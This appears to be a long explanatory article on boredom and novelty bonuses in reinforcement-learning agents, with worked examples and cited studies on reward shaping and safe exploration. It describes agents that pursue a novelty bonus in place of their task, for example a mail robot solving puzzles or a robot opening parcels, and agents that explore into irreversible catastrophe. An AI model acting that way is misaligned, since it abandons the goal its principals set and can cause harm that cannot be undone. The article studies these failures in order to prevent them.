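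The difference between 1.24% and 1.29% is statistically reliable but tiny. Another agent, given random rewards unrelated to learning, had an error of 1.63%. Most of the improvement over random movement therefore didn't depend on boredom. The simulated square also contained no randomness, so the experiment can't show whether devaluation protects an agent from a noisy screen.

Removing boredom gives better evidence that it can matter. In *Temporal Abstractions-Augmented Temporally Contrastive Learning*, Erraqabi, Machado and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to make its own map of a maze, in which places a few steps apart are close together. A high-level policy chooses a direction on the map, and a low-level skill moves the agent that way for a fixed number of steps. After a few such trips, the high-level policy receives a reward equal to the distance on the map between where the agent started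 and where it ended up.

The *boredom term* in the map's training shrinks the map distances along routes that the skills have travelled. Suppose that, on the map, the end of the first corridor is 10 units from the start and an unvisited spot around the corner is 8 units from it. The agent earns more reward by going to the end of the corridor again. If repeated trips shrink the corridor distance to 4 while the distance to the unvisited spot stays near 8, the unvisited spot becomes the better choice.

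With the boredom term, the agent explored all three test mazes. Without it, the agent stopped at the end of the first corridor in a U-shaped maze, stopped after the second room of a four-room maze, and explored only one arm of a T-shaped maze. The agent still had a reward for exploring in these runs, but it persisted too long with the furthest place it knew.

Erraqabi and colleagues illustrate this result with pictures of the learned maps and don't report how much of each maze the agents covered. The boredom term also made the maps more accurate. Without it, the maps put some rooms in the wrong order even when the agent started from places all over the maze during training. Some of the exploration lost without the term may therefore be due to a worse map rather than to a lack of boredom.

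### Boredom as opportunity cost

Both previous designs depend only on the current activity. An agent can also have a good reason to leave something interesting if it could do better elsewhere. Biologists who study how animals search for food have a rule for this, called the *marginal value theorem*. An animal should leave a patch of food when its current rate of reward falls below the average it can get elsewhere. *Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem* (Geana, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) traces the rule to a 1976 paper by Charnov.

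Suppose an activity brings in 10 units in the first minute, 6 in the second and 3.6 in the third, and the average elsewhere is 4 per minute. The agent should leave after the second minute, because it would get 0.4 units less by staying for a third.

The average has to include the time spent moving between activities. If every activity gives 10 units of reward in the first minute, 6 in the second, 3.6 in the third and so on, and moving to the next one takes two minutes, an agent that always leaves after one minute gets 10 units every three minutes, or 3.3 per minute. Leaving after two minutes gives 16 units every four minutes, or 4 per minute, and leaving after three gives 3.9 per minute. If moving took eight minutes, the agent would do best to stay for four.

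The rule needs only a running record of rewards, so the harness of a language-model agent could apply it. Learning progress and devaluation both need a model that is still training, and the model in a deployed language-model agent usually is not.

Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, extend the idea to information. They propose that people feel bored when some other activity has a higher total value, where

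total value = expected reward + value of information

The value of information depends on how much the agent's choices would improve if it knew more, and on how often it will face those choices again. An agent can learn little from a task that is too easy or purely random, which would explain why people find both boring. The value also falls as the end of a run approaches, since the agent will have less time to use what it learns.

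In one of their simulations, an agent chooses between two options. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second's reward starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 each round with equal probability, whether or not the agent chooses it. If the agent keeps choosing the first option, its best guess for the second stays at 0. But the chance that the second now gives more than 1 is 25% after two rounds and about 40% after sixteen. Eventually, checking the second option is worth giving up a round's reward, even though the first option hasn't changed.

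People do seem to give up reward for information in this way. Agrawal and colleagues describe experiments by Geana and others in which participants predicted a series of numbers. In one version, the numbers clustered around an average that people could learn. In another they were completely random, and in a third participants saw each answer in advance. When people could switch freely, they spent the most time on the learnable version, although the version with the answers paid the most. An agent built on this model of boredom might likewise leave the task with the highest reward to learn something.

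In a further experiment, researchers told some participants that a more interesting task was coming later. These participants rated their current task as more boring than the others did, even though they couldn't switch to the later one. An engineer who closely followed this account of boredom could end up with an agent whose commitment to a task depended on what other tasks it knew about.

### How boredom fails, and how to notice

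An agent may leave a task too early if the reward starts low. Suppose a task gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units of reward over five successive minutes, and the average elsewhere is 4 per minute. An agent that looks only at the current rate leaves after the first minute. If it stayed for all five, it would get 31 units, or 6.2 per minute. An agent guided by learning progress can also leave too early, because a model's error can stay flat for a long time before it falls.

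Geana and colleagues study activities of this type, in which the agent earns more as it gets better at predicting what will happen. Their model works backwards from the end of the game to find the value of staying and of leaving at each step, rather than using the current rate alone. These values include what one activity can teach the agent about the next. The resulting agent samples many activities briefly at first and stays longer in later ones. A designer can test whether an agent leaves too early by forcing it to continue in a random sample of runs and comparing the total reward with that of the runs in which it left.

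Boredom can also make an agent cycle between activities without finishing any of them. In another simulation by Agrawal and colleagues, the rewards at the two ends of a maze change places from time to time. The value of checking an end that the agent hasn't visited for N trials is

value of information = U₀ × (1 − e^(−kN))

where U₀ is the maximum value and k reflects how often the rewards move. With k = 0.1, the agent's interest in an end recovers to 63% of the maximum after ten trials away and to 95% after thirty. Going back makes sense in this maze because the rewards really do move. If a robot has two jobs that each take an hour of uninterrupted work, and its interest in the other job recovers every forty minutes, it will finish neither.

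The usual measures of exploration can miss this. Yu and colleagues divide their square into 2,500 cells and record the share that the agent has visited (*coverage rate*) and how evenly it has spread its time (*coverage entropy*). Coverage entropy drops when the agent lingers in a few cells. These measures reveal a stuck agent, but a robot that toured the whole building all day would score well on both. The number of switches per completed job is a better warning sign.

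Forgetting can revive an agent's interest even when nothing in the world has changed, because neural networks often get worse at old predictions while they train on new data. For example, a robot might reduce its error in one corridor from 1 to 1/8, earning 7/8 in learning progress. It then spends a week on another floor, and its error in the first corridor climbs back to 1. When it returns, it can earn the same 7/8 again. Unless the system subtracts reward for forgetting, the robot can repeat this cycle forever.

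A designer can detect forgetting by saving a fixed set of early observations and testing the model on them regularly. If the error on that set keeps rising and falling while the agent continues to receive rewards for learning progress, the agent is being rewarded for relearning what it forgot. Mixing old observations into later training should reduce the forgetting.

The hardest failure to prevent is an agent exploring an endless supply of new but useless things. Boredom gives the agent a reason to leave its current activity but doesn't ensure that the next one is better. *A Primer on the Role of Boredom in Self-Controlled Sports and Exercise* describes evidence that people who get bored during a pleasant experience tend to switch to an unpleasant one.

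In *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*, Seiler, Dan and colleagues (2022) gave people two buttons and no reward for pressing either. One button always showed the same picture, while the other drew from a library of 449 pictures of ordinary objects. Within a few dozen trials, participants were choosing the varied pictures about 80% of the time. They still grew bored. Average boredom ratings rose from 35 to 91 out of 100 over the whole session, which also included rounds with two equally monotonous or two equally varied buttons.

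Rewarding learning progress keeps an agent from getting stuck on static, but not on useless material that it can learn. A mail-delivery robot with an unlimited supply of solvable puzzles could make real progress on each one and never deliver the mail. Its novelty reward and prediction errors would both look normal, so the designer would have to check whether the learning helps with the job, for example by removing the puzzles in some runs and comparing the number of deliveries.

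## Adding a novelty reward without changing the agent's goal

The robot with the endless supply of puzzles can neglect the mail because its training adds the novelty reward to the task reward, r = r_task + βr_novelty. Enough novelty can then make up for the task reward it loses, and seeking novelty becomes a side objective. Designers can phase out the bonus, make the bonuses cancel out, or keep them separate from the task reward. These remedies have mathematical guarantees, but the guarantees depend on assumptions that often fail in practice.

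### When waiting beats finishing

Suppose that finishing a job pays 1 and ends the episode, and that the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent can also wait somewhere that pays a novelty reward of b at every step and never runs out. Finishing now is worth 1. Waiting forever is worth

βb + 0.9βb + 0.9²βb + … = βb / (1 − 0.9) = 10βb

Waiting is therefore worth more than finishing whenever βb exceeds 0.1. At βb = 0.2, waiting forever is worth 2, twice as much as doing the job. An agent that looks only one step ahead also never finishes. Waiting once and then finishing is worth 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, compared with 1 for finishing now, so the agent waits and then faces the same choice at the next step.

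The threshold is lower for more patient agents, falling to 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and 0.001 at γ = 0.999. It is also lower when the job is farther away. At γ = 0.9, if the job is ten steps down a familiar corridor that pays no bonus, going there is worth only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and waiting is worth more once βb exceeds 0.035. *Goal Hijacking*, a blog post on this problem, points out that designers could in principle raise the task reward until no amount of novelty could outweigh it. They would need to know the maximum novelty possible in the world.

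A bonus that shrinks with each visit makes the agent delay finishing rather than refuse to finish. With β = 1 and a bonus of 1/√N, the bonus for waiting again stays above 0.1 until about the hundredth visit, after which the agent finishes. This result depends on discounting, because the sum 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … grows without limit. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves that in a simple test world the undiscounted total of such a bonus is infinite whatever the agent does, so it gives no reason to prefer one policy to another.

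Keeping the side reward below the threshold isn't always enough either. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, used a game in which the agent has to find an invisible path by trial and error and returns to the start whenever it steps off. Finishing the path earned a reward of 1. They added a reward of about 0.0008 for stepping back onto a known tile. With γ = 0.995, collecting this small reward forever is worth about 0.16, so the best policy was still to finish. Yet the success rates of five kinds of agent with memory fell from 14–20% to 2–7%. Adding a novelty bonus on top of the side reward raised them to 18–62%.

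So a reward can leave the best policy unchanged and still stop training from finding it. The same study shows that a novelty bonus can do this too. When the task already rewarded progress along the path, one common bonus reduced success for four of the five kinds of agent, in one case from 75% to 61%.

### How bonuses changed play in small games

Scores alone don't show whether a bonus has changed what an agent does. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) therefore recorded where agents went in five small grid games. In two games of different sizes, the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. The others are an empty room, four connected rooms, and a room with a red door and a blue door that the agent must open in that order. The task reward comes only at the end of a successful episode and is larger for a faster finish.

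The researchers tested three bonuses: a visit count, inverse-model curiosity, and an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its own choice of actions unpredictable. They tuned β for each game and trained ten agents per combination, along with ten that had no bonus. They then ran the trained agents for 5,000 steps on each of ten layouts and counted the steps spent at each position. Their measure of changed behaviour is

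policy divergence = Σ |S − S′| / 5,000

where S and S′ are the step counts at a position with and without the bonus, and the sum runs over all positions. The result is 0 if the two agents divide their time identically and 2 if they never visit the same place. A divergence of 0.4 means that 20% of the agent's time has moved elsewhere.

| Bonus | Small key game | Empty room | Four rooms | Two doors |
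|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Entropy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Inverse-model curiosity | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The differences are large, but the bonuses may not have caused all of them. Two agents trained without a bonus would also differ by chance, and the study doesn't report by how much. The agents without a bonus also weren't a reliable standard for good play, since two of the ten failed to learn the small key game and two failed the two-door game.

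Score was the poorest guide to behaviour in the empty room, where any route towards the goal scores above 0.9. The entropy agents had a divergence of 0.77, largely because they kept to the efficient path along the top wall while the agents without a bonus used several routes. In the small key game, the count agents reached the top score fastest, but they took various paths to the key and favoured a route one tile longer than necessary.

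In the four rooms, all three bonuses lowered the average score without making the agents cover more ground. The curiosity and entropy agents spent too long searching inside rooms, which Villalobos-Arias and colleagues interpret as distraction by the bonus. In the large key game, however, four of the ten count agents learned the task, while none of the agents without a bonus did. The researchers conclude that the side effects may be less harmful than the literature suggests. Their conclusion is reasonable for small games in which novelty soon runs out, but the results give little evidence about worlds where it never does.

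### Letting the bonus fade

The simplest remedy is to reduce β to zero during training. After that, only the task reward counts, so the policy that earns the agent the most reward is also the best policy for the task. The agent can still fail to learn that policy if too little training remains or if it can't find the task reward without the novelty reward.

That assumption failed in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents with an RND bonus and steadily reduced its weight to zero by halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

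*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) found that a declining RND bonus outperformed a constant one across a wider set of 61 Atari games. No fixed schedule suits every game, because some need more exploration late in training. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends bonuses that fade by themselves once the agent has learned how its environment works, although *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) notes that designers may have to reduce the bonus's weight as well.

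Setting β to zero also doesn't remove past bonuses from the agent's value estimates, because a new weight affects only future rewards (*Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, 2020). In the waiting example, the agent has learned that waiting is worth 2. The first time it waits after the bonus ends, the target for that estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest target, the agent has to wait 69 more times before waiting looks worse than finishing. If the agent stops learning when the bonus ends, it will keep waiting.

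### Making the payments cancel

Another remedy is to subtract the bonus when the agent undoes the progress that earned it. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start. In Klassen's simplified version, every step carries a penalty of 1, and each step forward earns a bonus of 3. Going one step forward and one step back therefore earns 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat this forever. If each step back carries an additional penalty of 3, the round trip loses 2, just as it did without the bonus.

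Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and the agent's extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

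Every potential between the first and the last appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent's actions can't change that amount, so adding it can't make a worse policy rank above a better one.

In the waiting example, suppose the waiting place has a potential of 2. Each wait now gives a reward of 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, and waiting forever is worth −2. Finishing is worth 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. Both values have dropped by 2, so finishing is still better by 1.

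The guarantee requires potentials that depend only on the state. If γ = 1, every policy must also reach the end of the episode eventually, and the end must have a potential of 0. Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward of a different form changes the best policy in some environment. The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning, and it doesn't cover most novelty bonuses because they depend on where the agent has been.

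*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to such bonuses. Their version gives the agent the bonuses as usual, then subtracts them all at the last step of the episode, scaled up to offset the discounting. This worked in small grid worlds. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where episodes are long, the scaling became unmanageable and the agents never scored. At γ = 0.99, a bonus given 1,000 steps before the end leads to a deduction about 23,000 times as large.

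*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends this to Generalized Reward Matching, which can instead deduct each bonus after a fixed delay. With γ = 0.9 and a delay of one step, a bonus of 0.2 leads to a deduction of 0.22. The proof requires that each bonus be deducted exactly once and that its size not depend on later actions. In the 2025 *Montezuma's Revenge* tests, agents scored significantly lower with even the best delay than with ordinary RND.

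*Minding Motivation* also tested this method, with mixed results. The method cut the entropy agents' divergence in the two-door game from 0.99 to 0.55 and increased the number of count agents that learned the large key game from four to six out of ten. But it raised the count agents' divergence in the empty room from 0.42 to 0.79, and in the four rooms the count agents avoided the area around the goal. These agents probably hadn't finished learning, which the proof assumes.

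### Potentials that depend on history

Deducting every bonus at the end of an episode treats exploration as if its value ended there too. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object that what an agent learns in one episode can help it in the next. They use a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), a description of learning in which the state includes the agent's entire history h. The potential can then depend on that history:

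F = γφ(h after the step) − φ(h before the step)

They prove two guarantees. One is that in meta-learning, where a system searches for a good learning algorithm, history-based potentials never change which algorithm is best, because the same telescoping sum now covers the agent's whole lifetime. In a test with two slot machines, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%, a direct reward for sticking with the first machine to pay out produced agents that stuck with it too readily. Using the same quantity as a potential sped up meta-learning, and the resulting agents still reached the best strategy.

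The other guarantee covers ordinary RL but needs stricter conditions. The potential must have an upper limit and never fall during training. Over one episode, the extra rewards add up to the final potential minus a starting amount that the agent can't change. Because the potential is limited and never falls, it must eventually almost stop rising. From then on, a policy can gain almost nothing by trying to raise it, so the policy with the highest total reward is nearly the best for the task.

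For example, an agent faces 100 levers, only one of which gives a task reward, and the potential is the number of different levers it has tried. With γ = 0.9, the bonus for pulling a new lever is 0.9 higher than for pulling an old one. Once the agent has tried them all, the bonus is −10 for every pull, so only the task reward gives it a reason to prefer one lever over another. Agents with this bonus explored more and still settled on the right lever, while agents with an entropy bonus kept switching between it and the others.

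Lidayan and colleagues also tested an agent controlling a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Rewarding the agent directly for its distance from the bottom taught it to avoid the goal and keep collecting that reward. An ordinary potential based on current distance did no harm but didn't help. A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far helped the agent learn to reach the goal sooner.

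The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. If one ends early, the system has to give the remaining extra rewards at once, or ending early will change the total. The need for an upper limit is a bigger obstacle outside games. An agent that browses the web could keep raising its count of different pages read, so the bonus might never stop mattering. Prediction error doesn't qualify directly because it can rise and fall. Lidayan and colleagues suggest replacing part of it with the best accuracy so far on a fixed set of examples, which an agent can't keep improving forever by watching a noisy TV.

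### Keeping separate accounts

An agent can also keep one value estimate for the task reward and another for novelty. The system can then adjust a bonus only when it would make the wrong action look better. The 2025 method of Forbes and colleagues, called ADOPS, does this at every step:

1. One network estimates how much task reward the agent can expect from its current policy and from the action it has just taken. Another makes the same estimates for novelty.
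2. If the action is worse for the task than the current policy, the system reduces the bonus until the action is also worse in total.
3. If the action is at least as good for the task, the system raises the bonus if necessary so that the action doesn't lose out on novelty.

Suppose an agent currently finishes its task immediately. Under the task reward alone, finishing is worth 1 and waiting one step is worth 0.9. A novelty bonus of 0.2 would raise the value of waiting to 1.1, making it better than finishing, so the system cuts the bonus to just under 0.1.

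This preserves the best policies without requiring the bonus to fade or the episodes to end. It assumes that value estimates are accurate and that training never settles on a policy that a small change would clearly improve. Because early estimates are poor, Forbes and colleagues also tried phasing in the corrections. This version scored significantly higher than ordinary RND in *Montezuma's Revenge* over 20 runs, but the test covered only one game and one kind of bonus.

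Training two policies separates the novelty bonus from the agent's goal more strongly. An exploration policy collects experience and receives the bonus, while a task policy learns from the same experience using only the task reward. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021), the task policy solved one test even though the exploration policy, trained only on novelty, never did well at it. In a harder test, the two policies diverged and the task policy learned less well, because it had to learn from situations that its own choices would rarely have produced.

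### Constraining the bonus by the task reward

Chen and colleagues make the task reward a condition. Their method, EIPO, looks for the policy with the highest combined reward among those that earn as much task reward as the best possible policy. Nobody knows that maximum in advance, so the system trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it as a benchmark. The combined objective becomes

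(1 + α) × task reward + novelty reward

The system raises α when the combined policy earns less task reward than the benchmark, and lowers it when the combined policy earns more. In the waiting example, waiting is worth 2 and finishing is worth 1 + α, so finishing is worth more once α exceeds 1.

The researchers illustrated this with a map that had a reward at the top and a corridor at the bottom where dots moved to random places in every episode. The dots distracted an agent with an ordinary RND bonus, and it did worse than an agent with no bonus. With EIPO, α fell while the agent searched and rose after it found the reward.

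Across the 61 Atari games, an RND agent had an estimated 49% chance of outscoring an agent with no bonus. An EIPO agent had an estimated 65% chance of outscoring the agent with no bonus and a 59% chance of outscoring the one with the declining bonus. EIPO's gains were less consistent when the bonus came from inverse-model curiosity, possibly because the settings suited RND.

The exact constraint would rule out any loss of task reward, but EIPO only approximates it. The approximation assumes that the two policies behave alike and that the benchmark policy is close to the best. If neither policy has found the task reward, both earn 0 and the constraint has no effect. The agent is then free to explore, but the constraint offers no protection when the agent knows least.

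All of these guarantees protect the task reward as the designers wrote it. If the reward for delivering mail has no penalty for opening other people's parcels, a robot that opens them and still delivers on time loses no reward. EIPO would even favour opening them if the parcels were novel, because it selects the policy with the most novelty among those that are equally good for the task.

### Bonuses in training and in deployment

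If the designers freeze an agent's weights after training, removing the novelty bonus doesn't change its behavior, because a frozen policy doesn't use the reward to choose actions. Keeping the bonus active in deployment creates a different risk, because an agent that is still learning, or that plans its actions to collect novelty, can find distractions that never came up in testing.

*Minding Motivation* shows that training with a bonus can leave agents with different habits. The researchers recorded behaviour from saved models, and the count agents were still more likely than others to leave the usual route. But these agents had trained with the bonus until the end, and the test layouts came from the games they had trained on. They may have learned particular routes rather than a general attraction to new things. The fading experiment in *Montezuma's Revenge* suggests that exploratory habits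 may not last under further training, although it measured scores, not the agents' interest in novelty.

There appears to be no direct evidence that a training-time bonus leaves a lasting preference for novelty. An experiment could test this by training one group of agents with a bonus and another without, then training both on the task reward alone until they performed equally well. It would then freeze the weights and put both groups in an unfamiliar place where the novel things had nothing to do with the task. If the agents trained with the bonus made more detours towards those things, the bonus would have left a preference behind.

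The same gap exists for language models. Bonuses like the one in *CDE* reward unlikely text, so a model might keep an unusual style without becoming more likely to investigate its surroundings. Higher accuracy after training doesn't show whether that tendency has changed, and neither does the absence of a bonus in the deployed system.

Deploying a separate task policy that never received the bonus avoids part of the uncertainty. But that policy still learns from the explorer's experience, and in EIPO the two policies share the network layers that process images. Training for novelty can therefore influence what the task policy learns to detect.

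## Limiting exploration when mistakes cannot be undone

Even if a novelty reward never draws an agent away from its task, it can lead the agent to destroy itself or something valuable while exploring. This danger is easy to miss in games, which restart after every death. If the delivery robot rolls down a stairwell to find out what is at the bottom, restarting the episode won't undo the damage.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to a choice called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It can find out only by trying one, and it can't undo a wrong choice. Without more information or help, no learning method can guarantee a good result.

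### Why some agents must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a more general result about agents that are *asymptotically optimal*. In every environment that a computer program could describe, such an agent is certain to eventually do as well as possible from whatever situation it is then in. A wrecked robot at the bottom of the stairs therefore counts as optimal if it earns 0 whatever it does, because no policy could do better from there.

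The theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, the *No Heaven Assumption*, which is that the agent's value never gets arbitrarily close to 1 in the long run. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is a weighted average of its future rewards, so a value near 1 means almost perfect rewards over the period that carries most of the weight. The agent may still receive a perfect reward occasionally, even infinitely often.

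Imagine that the robot earns 0.5 per step for delivering mail and keeps passing a stairwell. Each time it drives onto the stairs, it has a 1% chance of a fatal fall. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the robot tries the stairs three times, survives, and never tries them again.
2. A second building could be identical except that a fourth attempt brings a reward of 1 at every step forever.
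3. The robot never makes a fourth attempt, so it sees the same things in both buildings and behaves the same way.
4. In the second building, it therefore keeps passing up a value of 1 and settling for 0.5, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.
5. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts, so an asymptotically optimal robot must keep trying the stairs for as long as it can.

If an agent has a 99% chance of surviving each attempt, its chance of surviving n attempts is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 attempts and 0.004% for 1,000. The proof covers any event that the agent keeps getting a recognisable chance to cause. With probability 1, each such event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning the agent stops getting real chances to cause it.

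Cohen and colleagues call an agent *incapacitated* if its own destruction has become inaccessible. They argue that a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it could no longer destroy itself, though they concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program. It doesn't always suit a robot either, because a caretaker can make a fall down the stairs inaccessible by locking the stairwell door, which takes away very little of the robot's power. An agent with many ways of doing damage would lose more, because someone would have to close off all of them.

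### What the theorem does not show

The theorem concerns a very strong guarantee over unlimited time and gives no timescale. A simpler robot might try the stairs at step t with probability 1/t. In its first million steps, it would make about 14 attempts and have a 13% chance of a fatal fall. A fatal fall is certain eventually, but the chance doesn't reach 50% until about step 10³⁰.

How fast the interest fades also matters. If the probability of an attempt is 1/t² instead, the robot makes fewer than two attempts on average over an infinite life, and its total risk stays below 2%. Boredom that sets in quickly enough can therefore protect the robot, but the robot may then never discover that the stairs lead somewhere better.

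An agent that chooses actions by their expected value may also stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second gives 0 at first and has a 50% chance of starting to give 1 at some unknown step. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the outset raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another try is worth at most 0.46, so the agent does better to take the first action from then on. This agent is not asymptotically optimal, because the second action might start giving 1 at step 500.

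The theorem doesn't apply to agents that use the novelty rewards described earlier, because none of those rewards comes with a guarantee for every computable environment. These agents can still be unsafe. Curious agents in the lava task often died, even though they weren't required to try everything.

### The inquisitive agent

The same three researchers had already designed an agent that meets the guarantee. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, call it Inq, for "inquisitive". It assigns a probability to every computable environment and updates these probabilities as it observes the world. Most of the time, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Otherwise, it follows an *expedition*, a plan of m steps chosen to teach it as much as possible about which environment it is in. At each step,

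probability of following an m-step expedition = min(1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain)

where the information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's beliefs after the expedition and before it, and η is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. Inq decides afresh at every step whether to continue, so long expeditions are rare. The limit for a two-step expedition is 1/12 per step, which gives at most a 1 in 144 chance of completing it.

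Inq's probability of exploring falls towards zero as it learns, because its initial uncertainty is finite and there is only a finite amount to find out. For example, it stops exploring a screen that shows coin flips once it has learned that the coin is fair. But the probability falls slowly enough that the theorem still applies.

No computer can run the full version, because it considers every computable environment. In grid worlds with a small set of possible environments, a simplified Inq did about as well as two earlier asymptotically optimal agents on a 10 × 10 grid and beat one of them on a 20 × 20 grid. These grids had no traps. When the researchers added traps for their 2020 paper, all three agents explored until they fell in.

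### Exploring in simulation

The simplest precaution is to let the agent make its fatal mistakes in a simulator. It eventually has to act in the real world, though, where the simulator may turn out to be wrong. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, address this with a method called SOOPER, which starts from a cautious policy already known to be safe:

1. The agent learns a model of the real system, using several networks whose disagreement shows where the model is uncertain.
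2. Inside the model, it trains a bolder policy, with a novelty reward for going where the networks disagree.
3. On the real system, it adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking the next action and then following the cautious policy.
4. If the total reaches a set budget, the cautious policy takes over. The new data then improve the model.

If the cost budget is 10 and the agent has already used 4, it may take an action forecast to add 5. An action forecast to add 7 would exceed the budget, so the cautious policy takes over. Inside the model, a takeover ends the episode, and the agent receives only a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would still earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid takeovers when it can safely earn more.

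Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, it earned about twice as much reward as the cautious policy and stayed within the safety limit throughout. The method needs a safe policy to start from and a reset after each episode. Its guarantee also limits the expected harm per episode, which is weak protection against a single disaster. If a crash counts as 1 unit of harm and the limit is 0.01, the guarantee allows roughly a 1% chance of a crash per episode, or a 63% chance of at least one crash over 100 episodes.

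For language-model agents, the simulator can be another model that generates imitation web pages or applications. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) recommends this for computer use because mistakes on real accounts may be irreversible, but warns that such a simulator only approximates hidden processes such as payments. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) ran four versions of a web agent on 150 tasks in both a simulated web and a real browser. Depending on the version, 35.6% to 51.8% of paired attempts succeeded only in simulation, and at most 2.4% succeeded only in the browser. Part of this difference comes from stricter grading in the browser.

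An agent can also ignore a simulator that is available while it works. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, the option of trying actions in simulation first. Some did so in fewer than 1% of cases, and most did slightly worse on interactive tasks when they had the option. The simulator for those tasks was an exact copy of the environment, so poor predictions can't explain this. Newer models may do better, but a designer who relies on simulation should have the harness require it before risky actions and check that the agent acts on the results.

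### Asking a mentor

Another option is to leave the exploring to someone who knows the dangers. In response to their own theorem, Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an agent that chooses its own actions when collecting reward and lets a mentor choose them when exploring. Mentee defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring falls to zero.

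Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than both the mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents, and it asked for help in 6.7% of steps. Its exploration is safe, but it could still walk into a trap while pursuing reward if it wrongly generalised from what it had seen.

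Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that in general an agent must either ask a mentor for help constantly or accept near-certain catastrophe. It can do better if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. The 2025 paper by Plaut and others builds on this with an agent that checks whether the mentor has taken the action it is considering in a similar situation. If the nearest such case is too different, the agent asks for help, copies the mentor's action and remembers it. The agent's average shortfall from the mentor's performance and the share of steps on which it asks both fall towards zero, without any resets.

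This proof assumes that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. That assumption would fail for a robot that can't tell a ramp from a staircase in its camera images. The number of questions can also be large. The proof's limit on questions over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps could require about 32,000 questions with one feature and more than 500,000 with ten.

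### Learning to fear danger

Designers can also penalise the agent for getting close to a catastrophe. *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) proposes this penalty to counter forgetting. Once an agent has learned to avoid a disaster, its recent experience no longer includes examples of it, so further training can lead the agent to repeat the mistake.

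"Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear" adds a second network, the fear model, to steer the agent away from catastrophes. After each catastrophe, the system labels the last few states before it as dangerous and earlier ones as safe. From these labels, the fear model learns to predict the probability F(s) that a state s will lead to catastrophe within the same number of steps. When an action leads to state s′, the system subtracts λF(s′) from the agent's learning target, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the fear model flags only states that the best policy would avoid anyway, the penalty doesn't change which policy is best.

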